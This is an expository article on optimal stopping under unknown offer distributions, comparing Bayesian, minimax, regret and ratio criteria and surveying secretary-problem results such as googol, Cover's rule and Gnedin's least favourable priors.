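# Minimax and Bayesian rules for secretary and search problems when the distribution of offers is unknown

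## Secretary problems, search problems and the criteria for judging a stopping rule

An optimal stopping problem is the problem of deciding when to stop watching a random sequence and act on it. In the best-known cases, a person sees offers one at a time, such as jobs, prices or candidates for a post, and must accept or pass over each one before the next arrives. A stopping rule specifies whether to accept or continue after every possible history of offers, or the probability of accepting if the rule is randomized. If the person knows the distribution of offers, she can calculate the best rule, usually by working backwards from the last offer. But the distribution is often unknown. A shopper who checks prices store by store, for example, may not know how prices are distributed, so each price she sees is both an offer she can accept and evidence about the prices to come.

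Statisticians and economists have two main ways of handling that ignorance. A Bayesian puts a probability distribution, the prior, over the possible distributions of offers, called environments here, and follows a stopping rule with the highest expected payoff under that prior. Such a rule is called a Bayes rule, which is distinct from Bayes's formula for updating beliefs. The alternative is to leave the environments unweighted, a situation economists call ambiguity, and look for a rule that performs tolerably in all of them. Performance can mean the payoff itself or the payoff compared with what was achievable, and a rule that is best by one measure can do badly by the other. How much the two approaches differ depends on the measure and on which of two large families the stopping problem belongs to.

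### Secretary problems

In a secretary problem the aim is to pick the best of n offers. Ferguson (1989), in *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?*, lists the features of the classical version. An employer has one post to fill and knows the number n of applicants. They arrive in random order, and she can rank those she has seen but learns nothing else about them. She cannot go back to an applicant she passed over, a condition called no recall. Her payoff is 1 if she hires the best of the n and 0 otherwise. The problem first appeared in print in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column in February 1960, though mathematicians had been sharing it for about ten years.

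An applicant who is better than everyone before is called a record. Only a record can be the best of all, so only records are worth accepting. A record at position j is the best of all n applicants with probability j/n, because the overall best is equally likely to be at any position. This probability rises with j, while the chance of winning by continuing cannot rise, because any plan available later was also available earlier. The employer should therefore use a cutoff rule, passing over everyone up to a certain point and then accepting the first record after it.

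Suppose she passes over the first r − 1 applicants, with r at least 2, and accepts the next record. She wins with applicant j if two things happen. Applicant j must be the best of all, which has probability 1/n. And she must not have stopped before j, which is the case exactly when the best of the first j − 1 applicants was among the r − 1 she passed over; that has probability (r − 1)/(j − 1). The two events are independent, because knowing that j is the best of all leaves the order of the earlier applicants as random as before. Adding up over j gives

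P(r) = ((r − 1)/n) × (1/(r − 1) + 1/r + … + 1/(n − 1)),

or (r − 1)/n times the sum of 1/(j − 1) for j from r to n. With four applicants the best choice is r = 2, which wins with probability 11/24, about 0.46. With eleven it is r = 5, which wins with probability about 0.40. Ferguson notes that Johannes Kepler, looking for a second wife after 1611, interviewed eleven candidates and settled on the fifth, although he had first gone back to the fourth, who turned him down.

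If she passes over a share x of the applicants, then as n grows the sum approaches an integral and the success probability approaches −x ln x. The derivative, −ln x − 1, is zero at x = 1/e, about 0.368, where the success probability is also 1/e. Even with a million applicants, she finds the best one more than a third of the time.

That figure applies to an observer who sees only ranks. In 1966, Gilbert and Mosteller worked out the case where the observer sees each offer's value and knows the distribution it came from. *Winning Rate in the Full-Information Best-Choice Problem* (Gnedin and Miretskiy, 2007) sets out the solution. Winning depends only on ranks, so the observer can replace each offer by its quantile, which reduces any continuous distribution to the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. With k offers still to come, she accepts a record if its value is at least a decision number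 d(k). This number is 1/2 with one offer left and about 0.69 with two left. As n grows, the probability of success under this rule approaches 0.580. Samuels (1993), in *Secretary Problems as a Source of Benchmark Bounds*, adds that the probability falls towards that limit, so it is at least 0.580 for every n.

Knowing the distribution therefore raises the probability of choosing the best offer by about 21 percentage points in a long sequence. This is partly because a cutoff rule rejects the first 37% of offers, while someone who knows the distribution can recognise an outstanding offer even if it comes first. For someone who sees the values but doesn't know their distribution, the probability is somewhere between these two cases, depending on what she does know about the distribution.

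### Search problems

Ferguson reserves "secretary problem" for problems in which the payoff depends only on the offers' relative ranks. In a search problem, the payoff is the value of the offer taken, less the cost of delay or looking. The oldest example he found is a lottery that Arthur Cayley published in 1875. A player draws a ticket and either keeps it or draws again from the rest, up to some maximum number of draws, and receives the value of the last ticket drawn. With tickets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds and two draws allowed, the player should keep a 3 or a 4 and otherwise draw again. This raises the expected payoff from 2.50 pounds to about 3.17. Cayley assumed the ticket values were known and solved the lottery by backward induction.

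Later versions have no last draw. Searching costs a fixed amount per offer, or payoffs shrink by a discount factor δ with each round. If the environment is known and the offers are independent draws from it, the best rule with discounting is to accept any offer at or above a reservation value c, the level that solves

c = δ × (expected value of the larger of c and the next offer).

The searcher is then indifferent between taking c now and drawing once more. With offers uniform between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.9, the reservation value is about 0.63. With offers uniform between 0 and 2, it is twice that, about 1.25. An offer of 0.8 is therefore worth taking in the first environment and worth refusing in the second, and a searcher who does not know which environment she is in cannot solve this problem by looking only at ranks. The cutoff rule in the secretary problem has the same chance of success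 whatever the distribution, but in a search problem, apart from the rule of not searching at all, the payoff of any sensible rule depends on the distribution.

### Four criteria on one decision

The criteria can disagree even in a decision with only two possible environments. Suppose someone holds an offer of 10 and can either accept it or wait for a final offer, which is worth 5 in environment L and 40 in environment H. There is no recall, so waiting means losing the first offer. Let q be the probability that the person waits. The expected payoff is 10 − 5q in L and 10 + 30q in H.

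A Bayesian who gives H probability p compares the payoff of 10 from stopping with the expected payoff of 5(1 − p) + 40p from waiting. Waiting is better only when p exceeds 1/7.

Maximin payoff ranks rules by their lowest expected payoff over the environments. The lowest payoff, 10 − 5q, occurs in L and is greatest at q = 0, so the person stops. The payoff of 40 from waiting in H does not affect this choice, and the person would still stop if it were four million.

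The other two criteria compare a rule's payoff with a benchmark. Here the benchmark is the payoff of the best rule for the true environment, which is 10 in L (by stopping) and 40 in H (by waiting). The worst-case ratio is the smallest share of the benchmark that a rule obtains in either environment. The share is 1 − q/2 in L and 1/4 + 3q/4 in H. As q grows, the first falls and the second rises, so the worst-case ratio is highest when the two are equal. This happens at q = 0.6, where the ratio is 0.7.

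Regret is the shortfall from the same benchmark, measured as a difference. It is 5q in L and 30(1 − q) in H. The minimax regret criterion minimizes the larger of the two, which gives q = 6/7, where both equal 30/7, about 4.3.

| Rule | Payoff in L | Payoff in H | Smallest share of benchmark | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 10 | 10 | 0.25 | 30 |
| Wait with probability 0.6 | 7 | 28 | 0.70 | 12 |
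| Wait with probability 6/7 | 5.7 | 35.7 | 0.57 | 4.3 |
| Wait | 5 | 40 | 0.50 | 5 |

Randomising can help under the ratio and regret rules, but a Bayesian never needs to do it. Savage (1972) gives the reason in *The Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954), which is that the expected payoff of a randomised choice is a weighted mean of the payoffs of its parts and so cannot exceed the largest of them. Mixing does help against an unweighted set of environments, because stopping is bad in H, waiting is bad in L, and a mixture is never as bad as the worse of the two. In the example, it raises the best guaranteed share from 0.5 to 0.7, but this guarantee holds only on average over the coin toss. If the coin lands on "stop", a person in environment H gets 10 out of a possible 40.

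At p = 1/7, every value of q has an expected payoff of 10. The ratio rule and the regret rule are therefore both Bayes rules under that prior, but this is weak agreement, because stopping, waiting and every mixture of the two are Bayes rules as well. Someone who held that prior would have no reason to toss the coin, and under any other prior tossing it has a lower expected payoff than the better of stopping and waiting. If H has probability one half, for example, the expected payoff is 22.5 from waiting, 20.7 from the regret rule, 17.5 from the ratio rule and 10 from stopping.

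*Procurement without Priors* (2025), a paper on purchasing contracts, treats the three non-Bayesian criteria as members of one family. The decision-maker subtracts λ times the benchmark from the payoff, where λ is between 0 and 1, and maximises the smallest value of the result. Setting λ = 0 gives maximin payoff, and λ = 1 gives minimax regret. The ratio criterion corresponds to the λ at which the maximised value is zero. In the example, the solution for any λ is to wait with probability 6λ/7, and the maximised value is zero at λ = 0.7, which is the best worst-case ratio. The ratio criterion lies between the other two, and in this example it is closer to minimax regret.

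The same paper cites scale invariance as an advantage of ratios, which are the same whether payoffs are in cents or dollars. But ratios do change when every payoff rises by the same amount, so they are informative only where a payoff of zero has a clear meaning. For example, adding an unconditional signing bonus of 100 to every payoff leaves the regret rule unchanged, but the ratio rule then waits with probability 0.825 and guarantees a share of 0.96.

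A different weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option the person does not take can change her choice between the others. Suppose she cannot randomise. Minimax regret then selects waiting, with a largest regret of 5, over stopping, with a largest regret of 30. If we add an option that pays 45 in L and nothing in H, the largest regret becomes 35 for stopping and 40 for both waiting and the new option, so she should stop. Critics raised this objection to the minimax rule early on. Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, a history of the period, reports Savage's answer that such a shift is reasonable when a group has to compromise, since some of its members may favour the new option. This answer has little force for a person deciding alone.

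### Why ratios against different benchmarks do not compare

In the example, the best rule for the true environment gets as much as someone who looks back at both offers and picks the larger, but only because neither environment involves chance. Suppose waiting in H instead brings 100 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The mean is still 40, so the best rule for H still gets 40 on average, and every rule has the same expected payoffs as before. But the best offer in hindsight is now worth 46 on average, because someone choosing in hindsight would keep the 10 in the 60% of cases where waiting brings nothing. Against the hindsight benchmark, the best worst-case ratio falls from 0.70 to 0.66, and the rule that achieves it waits with probability 0.68 instead of 0.6.

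Both benchmarks are in wide use. In *Robust Sequential Search*, Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020) measure a searcher against the best rule for the true environment, both at the start and after every history of offers. Computer scientists usually use the best offer in hindsight; *Online Algorithms for Repeated Optimal Stopping* (2025), for example, calls it the optimal offline profit and defines the competitive ratio by it. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk guarantee at least 1/4 of the best rule's payoff for a discounted search with recall. In the model without recall that *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (2026) discusses, the best constant guarantee is 1/e, or about 0.37, of the hindsight value. These two fractions don't show which searcher does better, because the payoffs, the recall rules and the benchmarks all differ. The classical 1/e is a different kind of quantity from both, since it is the probability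 of picking the best offer and gives no credit for the second best.

Judging rules by a difference instead of a ratio can also change their ranking for the same problem. *Additively Competitive Secretaries* (2026) measures secretary rules by their regret, which is how far the expected value of the chosen offer falls short of the best offer, with values between 0 and 1. The 1/e rule, which has the best possible competitive ratio, has a worst-case regret of about 0.632. The paper's rules reduce this to as little as 0.190.

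### Equaliser rules and least favourable priors

Abraham Wald developed most of the theory behind these comparisons. Giocoli recounts that Wald treated statistical problems from 1939 on as choices of action under an unknown distribution, and from 1945 as a game in which Nature picks the environment and the statistician picks the rule. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1949) used results on two-person zero-sum games to prove that, under weak conditions, there is a minimax rule, meaning one whose worst case is as good as possible. Wald was not a Bayesian and regarded priors as a mathematical tool, but he also showed that under fairly general conditions a minimax rule is a Bayes rule for some prior. That prior is called least favourable because the best performance any rule can achieve under it, by the criterion in use, is as poor as under any prior.

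Wald's definition of loss allowed it to be negative income, in which case minimizing the maximum loss is the same as maximizing the minimum payoff. In 1951 Savage argued for measuring loss as the shortfall from the best payoff attainable in the true environment. This quantity is now called regret, a word Savage avoided as "charged with emotion". Savage later abandoned the minimax approach, and the 1972 preface to the *Foundations* lists minimax rules among ill-founded devices.

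The link between priors and worst cases gives a short way to prove that a rule is minimax. A rule that performs equally well in every environment is called an equaliser, and an equaliser that is also Bayes against some prior is minimax. To prove this, let R(e, s) measure how badly rule s does in environment e, either as its regret or as its payoff or ratio with the sign reversed. Suppose that R(e, s*) = k for every e, and that s* has the lowest average R under a prior π. The worst case of any other rule is at least its average under π, which is at least k because s* is Bayes against π. Since the worst case of s* is k, no rule has a better worst case. The prior π is also least favourable, because s* averages k under every prior, so the best rule under any other prior averages at most k. *Minimax estimation* (Hoff, 2013) gives the general argument.

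All the non-Bayesian solutions to the example fit this pattern. Stopping pays 10 in both environments, the rule with q = 0.6 gets a share of 0.7 in both, and the rule with q = 6/7 has a regret of 30/7 in both. For payoff and for regret, a prior of 1/7 on H completes the proof. The ratio criterion averages shares instead, and its least favourable prior puts 2/5 on H. The two priors are consistent, because dividing each payoff by its benchmark (10 in L, 40 in H) makes a unit of payoff in H count for a quarter as much as one in L. Weights of 3/5 on L and 2/5 on H for the shares are therefore equivalent to odds of 6 to 1 in favour of L for the payoffs, which is the prior of 1/7 on H. Someone who cares about payoffs would have to convert a prior that justifies a ratio rule in this way before reading it as the probabilities of the environments.

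An equaliser rule need not be minimax if it is not also a Bayes rule. Always hiring the first applicant, for example, succeeds with probability 1/n in every environment but is not minimax. Hoff shows that the Bayes condition can be relaxed slightly. A sequence of priors suffices, provided the performance of their Bayes rules approaches the worst-case performance of the rule being tested. The standard example is estimating a normal mean with known variance, where no prior makes the sample mean a Bayes rule, but increasingly wide normal priors come arbitrarily close. The classical cutoff rule is an equaliser because it succeeds with the same probability whatever the distribution. It is harder to find priors against which an employer who sees the applicants' actual scores can do no better, or hardly better, than one who sees only their ranks.

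## The game of googol, in which an opponent chooses the numbers

Martin Gardner introduced the secretary problem in a 1960 column as a game called googol, after the number 10^100. One player, the opponent, writes a different positive number on each of n slips of paper. The numbers can be small fractions or larger than a googol. The slips are placed face down in random order, and the other player turns them over one at a time, trying to stop at the largest number. She cannot go back to an earlier slip, and if she turns them all over she has to take the last.

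The solution in the next month's issue was the cutoff rule. But as Ferguson pointed out, the player sees the numbers themselves as well as their ranks, and her opponent can choose them to make her task hard. The published solution did not address whether a rule that uses the actual numbers can guarantee a higher chance of success than the cutoff rule. It also did not address whether the opponent can choose his numbers so that even a player who knows his method can do no better than the cutoff rule.

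Each set of n numbers is an environment here, so an opponent who picks the set at random is in effect choosing a prior. The cutoff rule is an equaliser, so it is minimax if there is a prior against which no rule beats it. A yes to the second question therefore implies a no to the first. Ferguson found that Samuels had settled the first question in 1981, even for a player who knows that the numbers come from some uniform distribution, but that nobody had settled the second. He therefore answered the question in his title with "Nobody", and he gave the missing solution in the last part of his paper.

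### Ferguson's distribution

The opponent has to choose dependent numbers whose values do not help the player judge whether a larger one is still to come. If he draws the numbers independently from one distribution and she finds out which, she has the full-information problem and wins with probability at least 0.580. If he always writes the numbers 1 to n, she waits for n and always wins.

Ferguson, taking a hint from a learning model that T. J. Stewart published in 1978, makes the scale of the numbers random. The opponent first draws a number θ from a Pareto distribution, which has density

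α/θ^(α + 1) for θ above 1,

where α is a small positive number. He then draws the n numbers independently and uniformly between 0 and θ. The player may know all of this, including α, but she does not know θ.

Suppose she has seen j numbers, and let m be the largest of them, or 1 if they are all below 1. Each number she sees multiplies the density of θ by 1/θ and rules out every θ smaller than that number. Her updated density for θ is therefore (α + j) × m^(α + j)/θ^(α + j + 1) for θ above m, which is another Pareto distribution. For a given θ, the remaining n − j numbers all fall below m with probability (m/θ)^(n − j). Averaging this over θ gives

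∫ (m/θ)^(n − j) × (α + j) × m^(α + j)/θ^(α + j + 1) dθ = (α + j)/(α + n),

where the integral runs from m to infinity. The value of m cancels. A current maximum above 1 is thus the largest of all n numbers with probability (α + j)/(α + n), whatever values she has seen. For a given θ, a high number is harder to beat than a low one, but it is also evidence that θ is high, and under this prior the two effects offset each other exactly. When α is close to zero the probability is close to j/n, which is what someone who saw only the ranks would calculate.

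Numbers below 1 could still help the player, so Ferguson gives her a bonus win if none of the numbers exceeds 1. This happens with probability α/(α + n), whatever she does. With the bonus, she has no reason to accept anything except a record above 1. Her chance of winning with such a record rises with j, so, as in the classical problem, her best rule is to pass over the first r − 1 numbers and take the next record above 1.

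Under that rule she accepts number j if none of the numbers from r to j − 1 raises the maximum m and number j does. The first event has probability (α + r − 1)/(α + j − 1), by the formula above applied to a sequence of length j − 1. The second then has probability 1/(α + j). Multiplying both by (α + j)/(α + n), the chance that number j is the largest of all, gives (α + r − 1)/((α + n)(α + j − 1)). Adding up over j and including the bonus,

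P(r, α) = α/(α + n) + ((α + r − 1)/(α + n)) × (1/(α + r − 1) + 1/(α + r) + … + 1/(α + n − 1)).

As α falls to 0, the bonus disappears and the rest approaches P(r), the success probability in the classical problem. So for any margin ε > 0, the opponent can choose an α for which no rule beats the best cutoff rule by more than ε.

With three slips, the best cutoff rule passes over the first number, takes the next record and wins with probability 1/2. For r = 2 the formula simplifies to (1 + α)/(2 + α), which is about 0.524 when α = 0.1, compared with 0.400 for r = 1 and 0.355 for r = 3. Most of the excess over 1/2 comes from the bonus. Without the bonus, a player who knows that α = 0.1 can improve on the cutoff rule only by passing over the second number when it is a record below about 0.74, because a larger number is then more likely than not to follow. This raises her chance of winning to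 about 0.504. With α = 0.01, the values fall to 0.5025 with the bonus and 0.5005 without it.

As α falls to 0, the Bayes rule's advantage over the cutoff rule therefore shrinks to 0, so the cutoff rule is minimax. It is also nearly a Bayes rule. With three slips and α = 0.1, a player who knows the prior and still uses the cutoff rule lowers the probability of winning by less than half a percentage point.

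It is only nearly a Bayes rule because the opponent cannot set α to 0. The logarithm of θ has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the prior spreads more evenly over orders of magnitude as α falls. In the limit, θ would be as likely to lie between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on. No probability distribution has that property, because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1. Statisticians call such a limit an improper prior.

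### Two slips

This left open whether some other prior makes the cutoff rule exactly optimal for a player who sees the numbers. With two slips, no prior does. Someone who sees only ranks learns nothing from the first slip, since the first number is always the highest so far, and wins with probability 1/2 whether she keeps it or takes the second. In 1987 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a rule that does better. The player draws a threshold at random from a normal distribution, keeps the first number if it is at least as large as the threshold, and otherwise takes the second. She is certain to win if the threshold falls between the two numbers, and wins with probability 1/2 if it falls above or below both. A normal distribution gives every interval positive probability, so her chance of winning is above 1/2 for every possible pair.

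Diamond's *A Generalized Cover's Problem* (2018) gives a one-line proof of a more general version. If the two numbers are s < l and the player keeps a first number x with probability f(x), she wins with probability 1/2 + (f(l) − f(s))/2, which exceeds 1/2 for any strictly increasing f.

The threshold needs to be random, or at least well placed. Gnedin (2016), in *Guess the Larger Number*, points out that a fixed threshold inside the range of the opponent's numbers can fail. If the opponent writes either 1 and 2 or 7 and 8, a threshold of 5 never falls between the two numbers. Samuels presents the argument with a fixed threshold anywhere in that range, but the conclusion still holds because a player who knew the opponent's distribution could always find a fixed threshold that works.

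The advantage can be very small. With a standard normal threshold, the player wins against the numbers 1 and 2 with probability 0.57, but against 10 and 11 she gains practically nothing. The opponent has to make her uncertain whether the number she sees is the larger or the smaller of its pair. Writing numbers that are close together is not enough, since a player who knows which pair he uses can win every time. In Gnedin's example, he picks β at random from the whole numbers 1 to k and writes β and β + 1. The number she sees then helps her only if it is 1 or k + 1, and her best chance of winning is 1/2 + 1/(2k).

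By raising k, the opponent can bring her chance of success as close to 1/2 as he likes, but not to exactly 1/2, because Cover's rule succeeds with probability greater than 1/2 against every distribution. With two slips, keeping the first number regardless is still minimax, since no rule can guarantee more than 1/2, even though Cover's rule always has a higher chance of success. The minimax criterion therefore permits a rule that no Bayesian with a proper prior would follow.

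If the opponent can write only whole numbers from 1 to N, the player can guarantee a win probability of at least 1/2 + 1/(2(N − 1)) by drawing her threshold at random from 2 to N. No rule guarantees more. This bound is about 0.556 for N = 10 and 0.505 for N = 100.

### Three slips

Stephen Silverman and Arthur Nádas found a distribution that makes the cutoff rule exactly optimal for n = 3, so the negative answer for two slips does not carry over to three. Samuels reports that the result came "to the surprise of many".

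They started from two conditions. The first is that accepting the first number must never be better than passing it over. Given the first number's value, let p be the probability that it is the largest of the three and q the probability that it is the smallest. Passing it over and taking the next record always wins if the first number is the middle one, wins half the time if it is the smallest, and loses if it is the largest, so the probability of winning is 1 − p − q/2. Accepting the first number wins with probability p, so p + q/4 must be at most 1/2 for every value of the first number. The second condition is that the larger of the first two numbers must be the largest of all with probability at least 1/2, whatever the two values are.

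Ferguson's prior satisfies the first condition when α is small but not the second. If α = 0.1 and the larger of the first two numbers is 0.5, it is the largest of all with probability only 0.34, because θ is always above 1 and the third number is therefore likely to be higher. Silverman and Nádas also let θ fall below 1. They draw it uniformly between 0 and 1 with probability t, and otherwise from Ferguson's Pareto distribution. Both conditions hold if α lies between 3t/(2 − 3t) and 2t/(1 − 2t), as when t = 0.1 and α = 0.2. A maximum of 0.5 after two numbers is then the largest of all with probability 0.57, and this probability is at least 1/2 whatever the first two numbers are. A player who knows the distribution and sees every number can do no better than the cutoff rule, which wins exactly half the time.

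With three slips, the cutoff rule has no rival like Cover's. *Three Envelopes* (Hart, 2006) proves that it is the only rule that wins with probability at least 1/2 against every set of three numbers. The main step applies any rule with this guarantee to a low number x and two higher numbers so close together that the rule is almost equally likely to keep either of them if it comes first. Let a(x) be the probability that the rule keeps x when x comes first. The chances of winning in the six possible orders add up to at most 3 − a(x), plus an error that vanishes as the two higher numbers approach each other. Winning with probability at least 1/2 requires a total of at least 3, so a(x) must be 0. Since x could be any number, the rule never keeps the first number it sees. A similar argument shows that it always keeps the second if that is larger than the first.

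### Gnedin's solution for every n above two

Gnedin (1994), in *A Solution to the Game of Googol*, settled the general question by constructing, for every n above 2, a distribution of the numbers under which a rule based only on ranks is optimal among all rules, including those that use the values. This distribution is an exact least favourable prior and gives the opponent a minimax strategy.

Gnedin's later paper on guessing the larger number gives an explicit density that shows how this can work. The opponent again draws numbers uniformly between 0 and θ, but θ now has density (δ/2) × θ^(δ − 1) below 1 and (δ/2)/θ^(δ + 1) above 1, for some small positive δ. The logarithm of θ is then spread symmetrically around zero, so very small numbers are about as uninformative as very large ones. Gnedin shows that, if δ is small enough, the chance that the largest of the first j numbers is also the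 largest of all n stays within any chosen margin of j/n, whatever the value of that number. With three slips and δ = 0.1, this chance is between 0.310 and 0.355 after one number and between 0.655 and 0.677 after two.

Approximate probabilities are enough here because the player has only two choices at each record. When n is above 2, one choice is strictly better than the other at every record in the classical problem, so a small enough change in the probabilities does not alter any decision. With three slips, δ = 0.1 is small enough. With two slips, keeping the first number and taking the second are equally good, so any change in the probabilities makes one of them better. With δ = 0.1, the chance that the first number is the larger runs from 0.474 to 0.524 depending on its value, and the player can do better by knowing whether that chance is above or below 1/2.

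*Which is the Larger Number?* (Gnedin, 2012) analyses a card game in which the same thing happens. The opponent writes a different number on each of 52 cards, which are split into two piles. The player looks through one pile and guesses which pile contains the highest number. If the piles have 25 and 27 cards, the opponent can choose the numbers so that the player can do no better than name the larger pile without looking, which is right with probability 27/52. If the piles are equal, comparing the highest card she sees with a random threshold always gives her a better than even chance of being right.

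### How far the result extends

Winning at googol depends only on the order of the numbers, so the opponent can apply any increasing function to them without changing the game. For instance, he could replace each number x by x/(1 + x), which puts them all between 0 and 1. He therefore needs an unlimited supply of different numbers, but they need not be large. In *Online Ordinal Problems*, Gravin, Sun and Tang (2022) show that with n slips, whole numbers up to the order of (n/ε)^n are enough to limit the advantage of seeing the values to less than ε. For ten slips and an advantage of at most 0.01, that is about 10^30, ignoring a constant factor. An employer who scores applicants out of 100 uses far fewer values, so the proof that scores are useless does not apply to her.

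The same paper shows that seeing the values gives a player almost no advantage in any sequential problem whose payoff depends only on ranks, if the range of numbers is large enough. Earlier proofs for particular problems used Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, to find numbers on which a given rule behaves almost like a rank-based rule, so an opponent would have to know the player's rule to choose them. Gravin and colleagues, like Ferguson, construct a single distribution that works against every rule. But their general construction uses numbers as large as a tower of n − 1 exponents, and they describe a guessing game with a die in which numbers of nearly that size are necessary.

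An opponent who can make the advantage of seeing the values arbitrarily small cannot always eliminate it. Gnedin and Krengel (1996), in *Optimal selection problems based on exchangeable trials*, show that for some other losses based on rank, no distribution makes the values completely useless. One example is minimising the expected rank of the chosen offer. When n is even, they construct randomised rules that use the values and do strictly better than every rank-based rule, whatever the distribution. Hill and Krengel (1992) extend the minimax result for the best-choice problem to a player who knows only an upper limit on the number of slips.

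The result of Gravin and colleagues also applies to a version of googol in which the player has some data in advance. In the two-sided game, each card has a number on both sides, and a coin toss decides which side lies face up. The player sees all the face-up numbers first, then turns the cards over one by one and tries to stop at the largest of the hidden numbers. This is at least as hard as choosing among offers from different unknown distributions after seeing one earlier draw from each. Rules that only compare numbers cannot guarantee a chance of winning above about 0.5024, and by the result of Gravin and colleagues, neither can any other rule. Li (2026), in *Exact Tightness for Single-Sample Max-Prob Prophet Secretary*, proves that a comparison rule reaches this limit for every number of cards. The best earlier guarantee was 0.5009. The rule accepts a record only after a waiting time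 that depends on how many face-up numbers are larger. In most cases it waits longer if the record is smaller than the number on the other side of its own card. Seeing one number per card in advance raises the guarantee for long sequences from 0.368 to 0.502.

### The opponent's prior when there is no opponent

Most people who have to choose among applicants or offers do not face an opponent who picks the numbers. For them, Gnedin's prior shows that the cutoff rule is compatible with Bayesian reasoning when n is above 2, because the rule is optimal under some coherent set of beliefs. It does not show that anyone should hold those beliefs. The prior is chosen to make the player's task as hard as possible, not to represent what an employer believes about her applicants.

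How odd the beliefs would have to be depends on the number of offers and how closely the prior has to match. Under Ferguson's prior with α = 0.01, the median of θ is about 10^30, and θ exceeds a googol one time in ten. Hardly anyone is that uncertain about the scale of a wage or a test score. Gnedin's density with δ = 0.1, which is vague enough for three slips, is less extreme and gives a probability of one half that θ lies between 1/1,024 and 1,024. An employer with beliefs like these, who has three applicants and a scoring system she has never seen before, would lose nothing by using only the ranks.

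A Bayesian who keeps to the usual axioms of probability can know little enough about the numbers for the cutoff rule to be her best choice, but she cannot be completely ignorant in the sense Bruce Hill proposed in 1968. Hill's assumption is that the next observation is equally likely to fall into any of the gaps between and beyond the observations so far. As Gnedin recounts, Hill proved, with a threshold argument like Cover's, that no ordinary probability distribution satisfies this assumption when the order of the observations carries no information and ties are impossible. David Lane and William Sudderth later showed that it can hold if probabilities only have to add up over finitely many events.

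An employer who knows something about the scores has a much better chance of hiring the best applicant if she uses it. Suppose she believes that three applicants' scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Her Bayes rule is to accept the first applicant if he scores at least about 0.69, the second if he beats the first and scores at least 0.5, and otherwise the third. If her belief is correct, this rule hires the best applicant with probability 0.684, compared with 0.5 under the cutoff rule. But if she is wrong about the scale and all the scores are below 0.5, she always hires the last applicant, and if they are all above 0.69, she always hires the first. In both cases her chance of hiring the best is only a third.

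If she had to choose between these two rules, and a wrong belief always led to one of those two bad cases, she should prefer the Bayes rule when she is more than about 47% sure of her belief. But that choice is artificial, because a Bayesian with such doubts would include other scales in her prior and use the first scores to learn which one she faces. How much this helps depends on what she knows about the shape of the distribution.

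## Secretary problems in which part of the distribution is known

An employer who sees applicants' scores may know, for instance, that the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution but not know its mean or variance. Statisticians call this partial information. The environments are then the distributions in a family, and a rule's guaranteed success is its lowest chance of picking the best applicant over that family. For continuous distributions and a long sequence of applicants, the best guarantee lies between 0.368, the cutoff rule's chance of success, and 0.580, the chance that someone who knows the distribution can achieve.

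As the number of offers n grows, the highest probability of choosing the best offer that a rule can guarantee approaches 0.368 if nothing is known about the distribution and 0.580 if the distribution is known exactly. Samuels compares three families of distributions that cover this range. For normal distributions with unknown mean and variance, the limit is 0.580, the same as if both were known. For uniform distributions of known width but unknown position, it is 0.435, about a third of the way from 0.368 to 0.580. For uniform distributions with both endpoints unknown, the cutoff rule is minimax for every n, so knowing that the distribution is uniform doesn't improve the guarantee.

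| What she knows | Best guaranteed success, long sequence | Chance of lasting at which she starts to accept a record |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, endpoints unknown | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Uniform, width known | 0.435 | 0.415 |
| Normal, mean and variance unknown | 0.580 | 0.447 |
| The exact distribution | 0.580 | 0.447 |

A record lasts if no later offer beats it. A searcher who knows the distribution better can expect more from continuing, so she has to be more certain that a record will last before she accepts it.

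### What early offers reveal about the upper tail

If a share v of the distribution lies above a record and r offers remain, the probability that no later offer beats it is (1 − v)^r. Someone who knows the distribution knows v, and with many offers left she accepts a record if v is at most about 0.804/r. Everyone else has to infer v from the offers so far.

An observer who sees only ranks still knows something about v. For any continuous distribution, the share of the distribution above the largest of j offers has a mean of 1/(j + 1) and a standard deviation almost as large. The question is how much more the observer would learn about v from seeing the values.

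With normal distributions they add a great deal, because every offer, even a mediocre one, helps her estimate the mean. If the variance is known, the record after 400 offers is typically about 2.8 standard deviations above the mean, and an error of one standard error in the estimated mean changes the estimate of v by about 16%. After 10,000 offers, such an error changes it by about 4%. The errors are larger if she also has to estimate the variance, but they shrink in the same way, so in a long sequence she can decide almost as if she knew the distribution.

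Only the smallest and largest offers so far carry information about the endpoints of a uniform distribution. After j offers, the upper endpoint is above the record by an unknown amount, about 1/j of the distribution's width. If both endpoints are unknown and the searcher has the flat prior that Samuels uses in the proof described below, seeing the values leaves her with the same beliefs about v as knowing only the ranks. A record at position j is then the largest of all n offers with probability j/n, however high it is.

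If she knows the width, the smallest offer gives her a second clue, because the upper endpoint cannot be more than one width above it. Let the width be 1 and let R be the difference between the largest and smallest offers so far. Given R, the gap between the record and the upper endpoint is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 − R. The rule in *On a Best Choice Problem with Partial Information* (Petruccelli, 1980) accepts a record if 1 − R is small enough. When the number of offers left, r, is large, the threshold is about 2.12/r. But after j offers, the smallest is also about 1/j away from its own endpoint, so the clue never becomes precise compared with the gap it helps to estimate, and the guarantee stays well below 0.580.

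The difference already appears with four offers. The cutoff rule, which passes over only the first, wins with probability 0.458. If the width is 1, it is better to pass over the second offer as well when it beats the first by less than about 0.29, because two offers so close together leave a lot of room for higher ones. This raises the probability of winning to 0.483. Someone who knows both endpoints wins with probability 0.655.

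In the normal family, Bayesian and minimax rules have nearly the same average probability of winning when the sequence is long. Under any prior over the normal distributions, the Bayes rule wins on average at least as often as the minimax rule and at most as often as someone who knows the distribution. Both bounds approach 0.580 as the sequence grows.

### Invariance and the Hunt–Stein theorem

To prove that a guarantee is the best possible, one must show that no rule can beat it, even a rule that treats a score of 17 differently from all others. The proofs use invariance to do this. Adding a constant to every score and multiplying the result by a positive number, as in a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit, turns one uniform distribution into another and leaves the ranks the same. An invariant rule makes the same decisions before and after any such change. Its decisions might, for example,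 depend only on where the new score lies between the lowest and highest so far. Any uniform distribution can be turned into any other in this way, so an invariant rule has the same chance of success in all of them, which makes it an equaliser.

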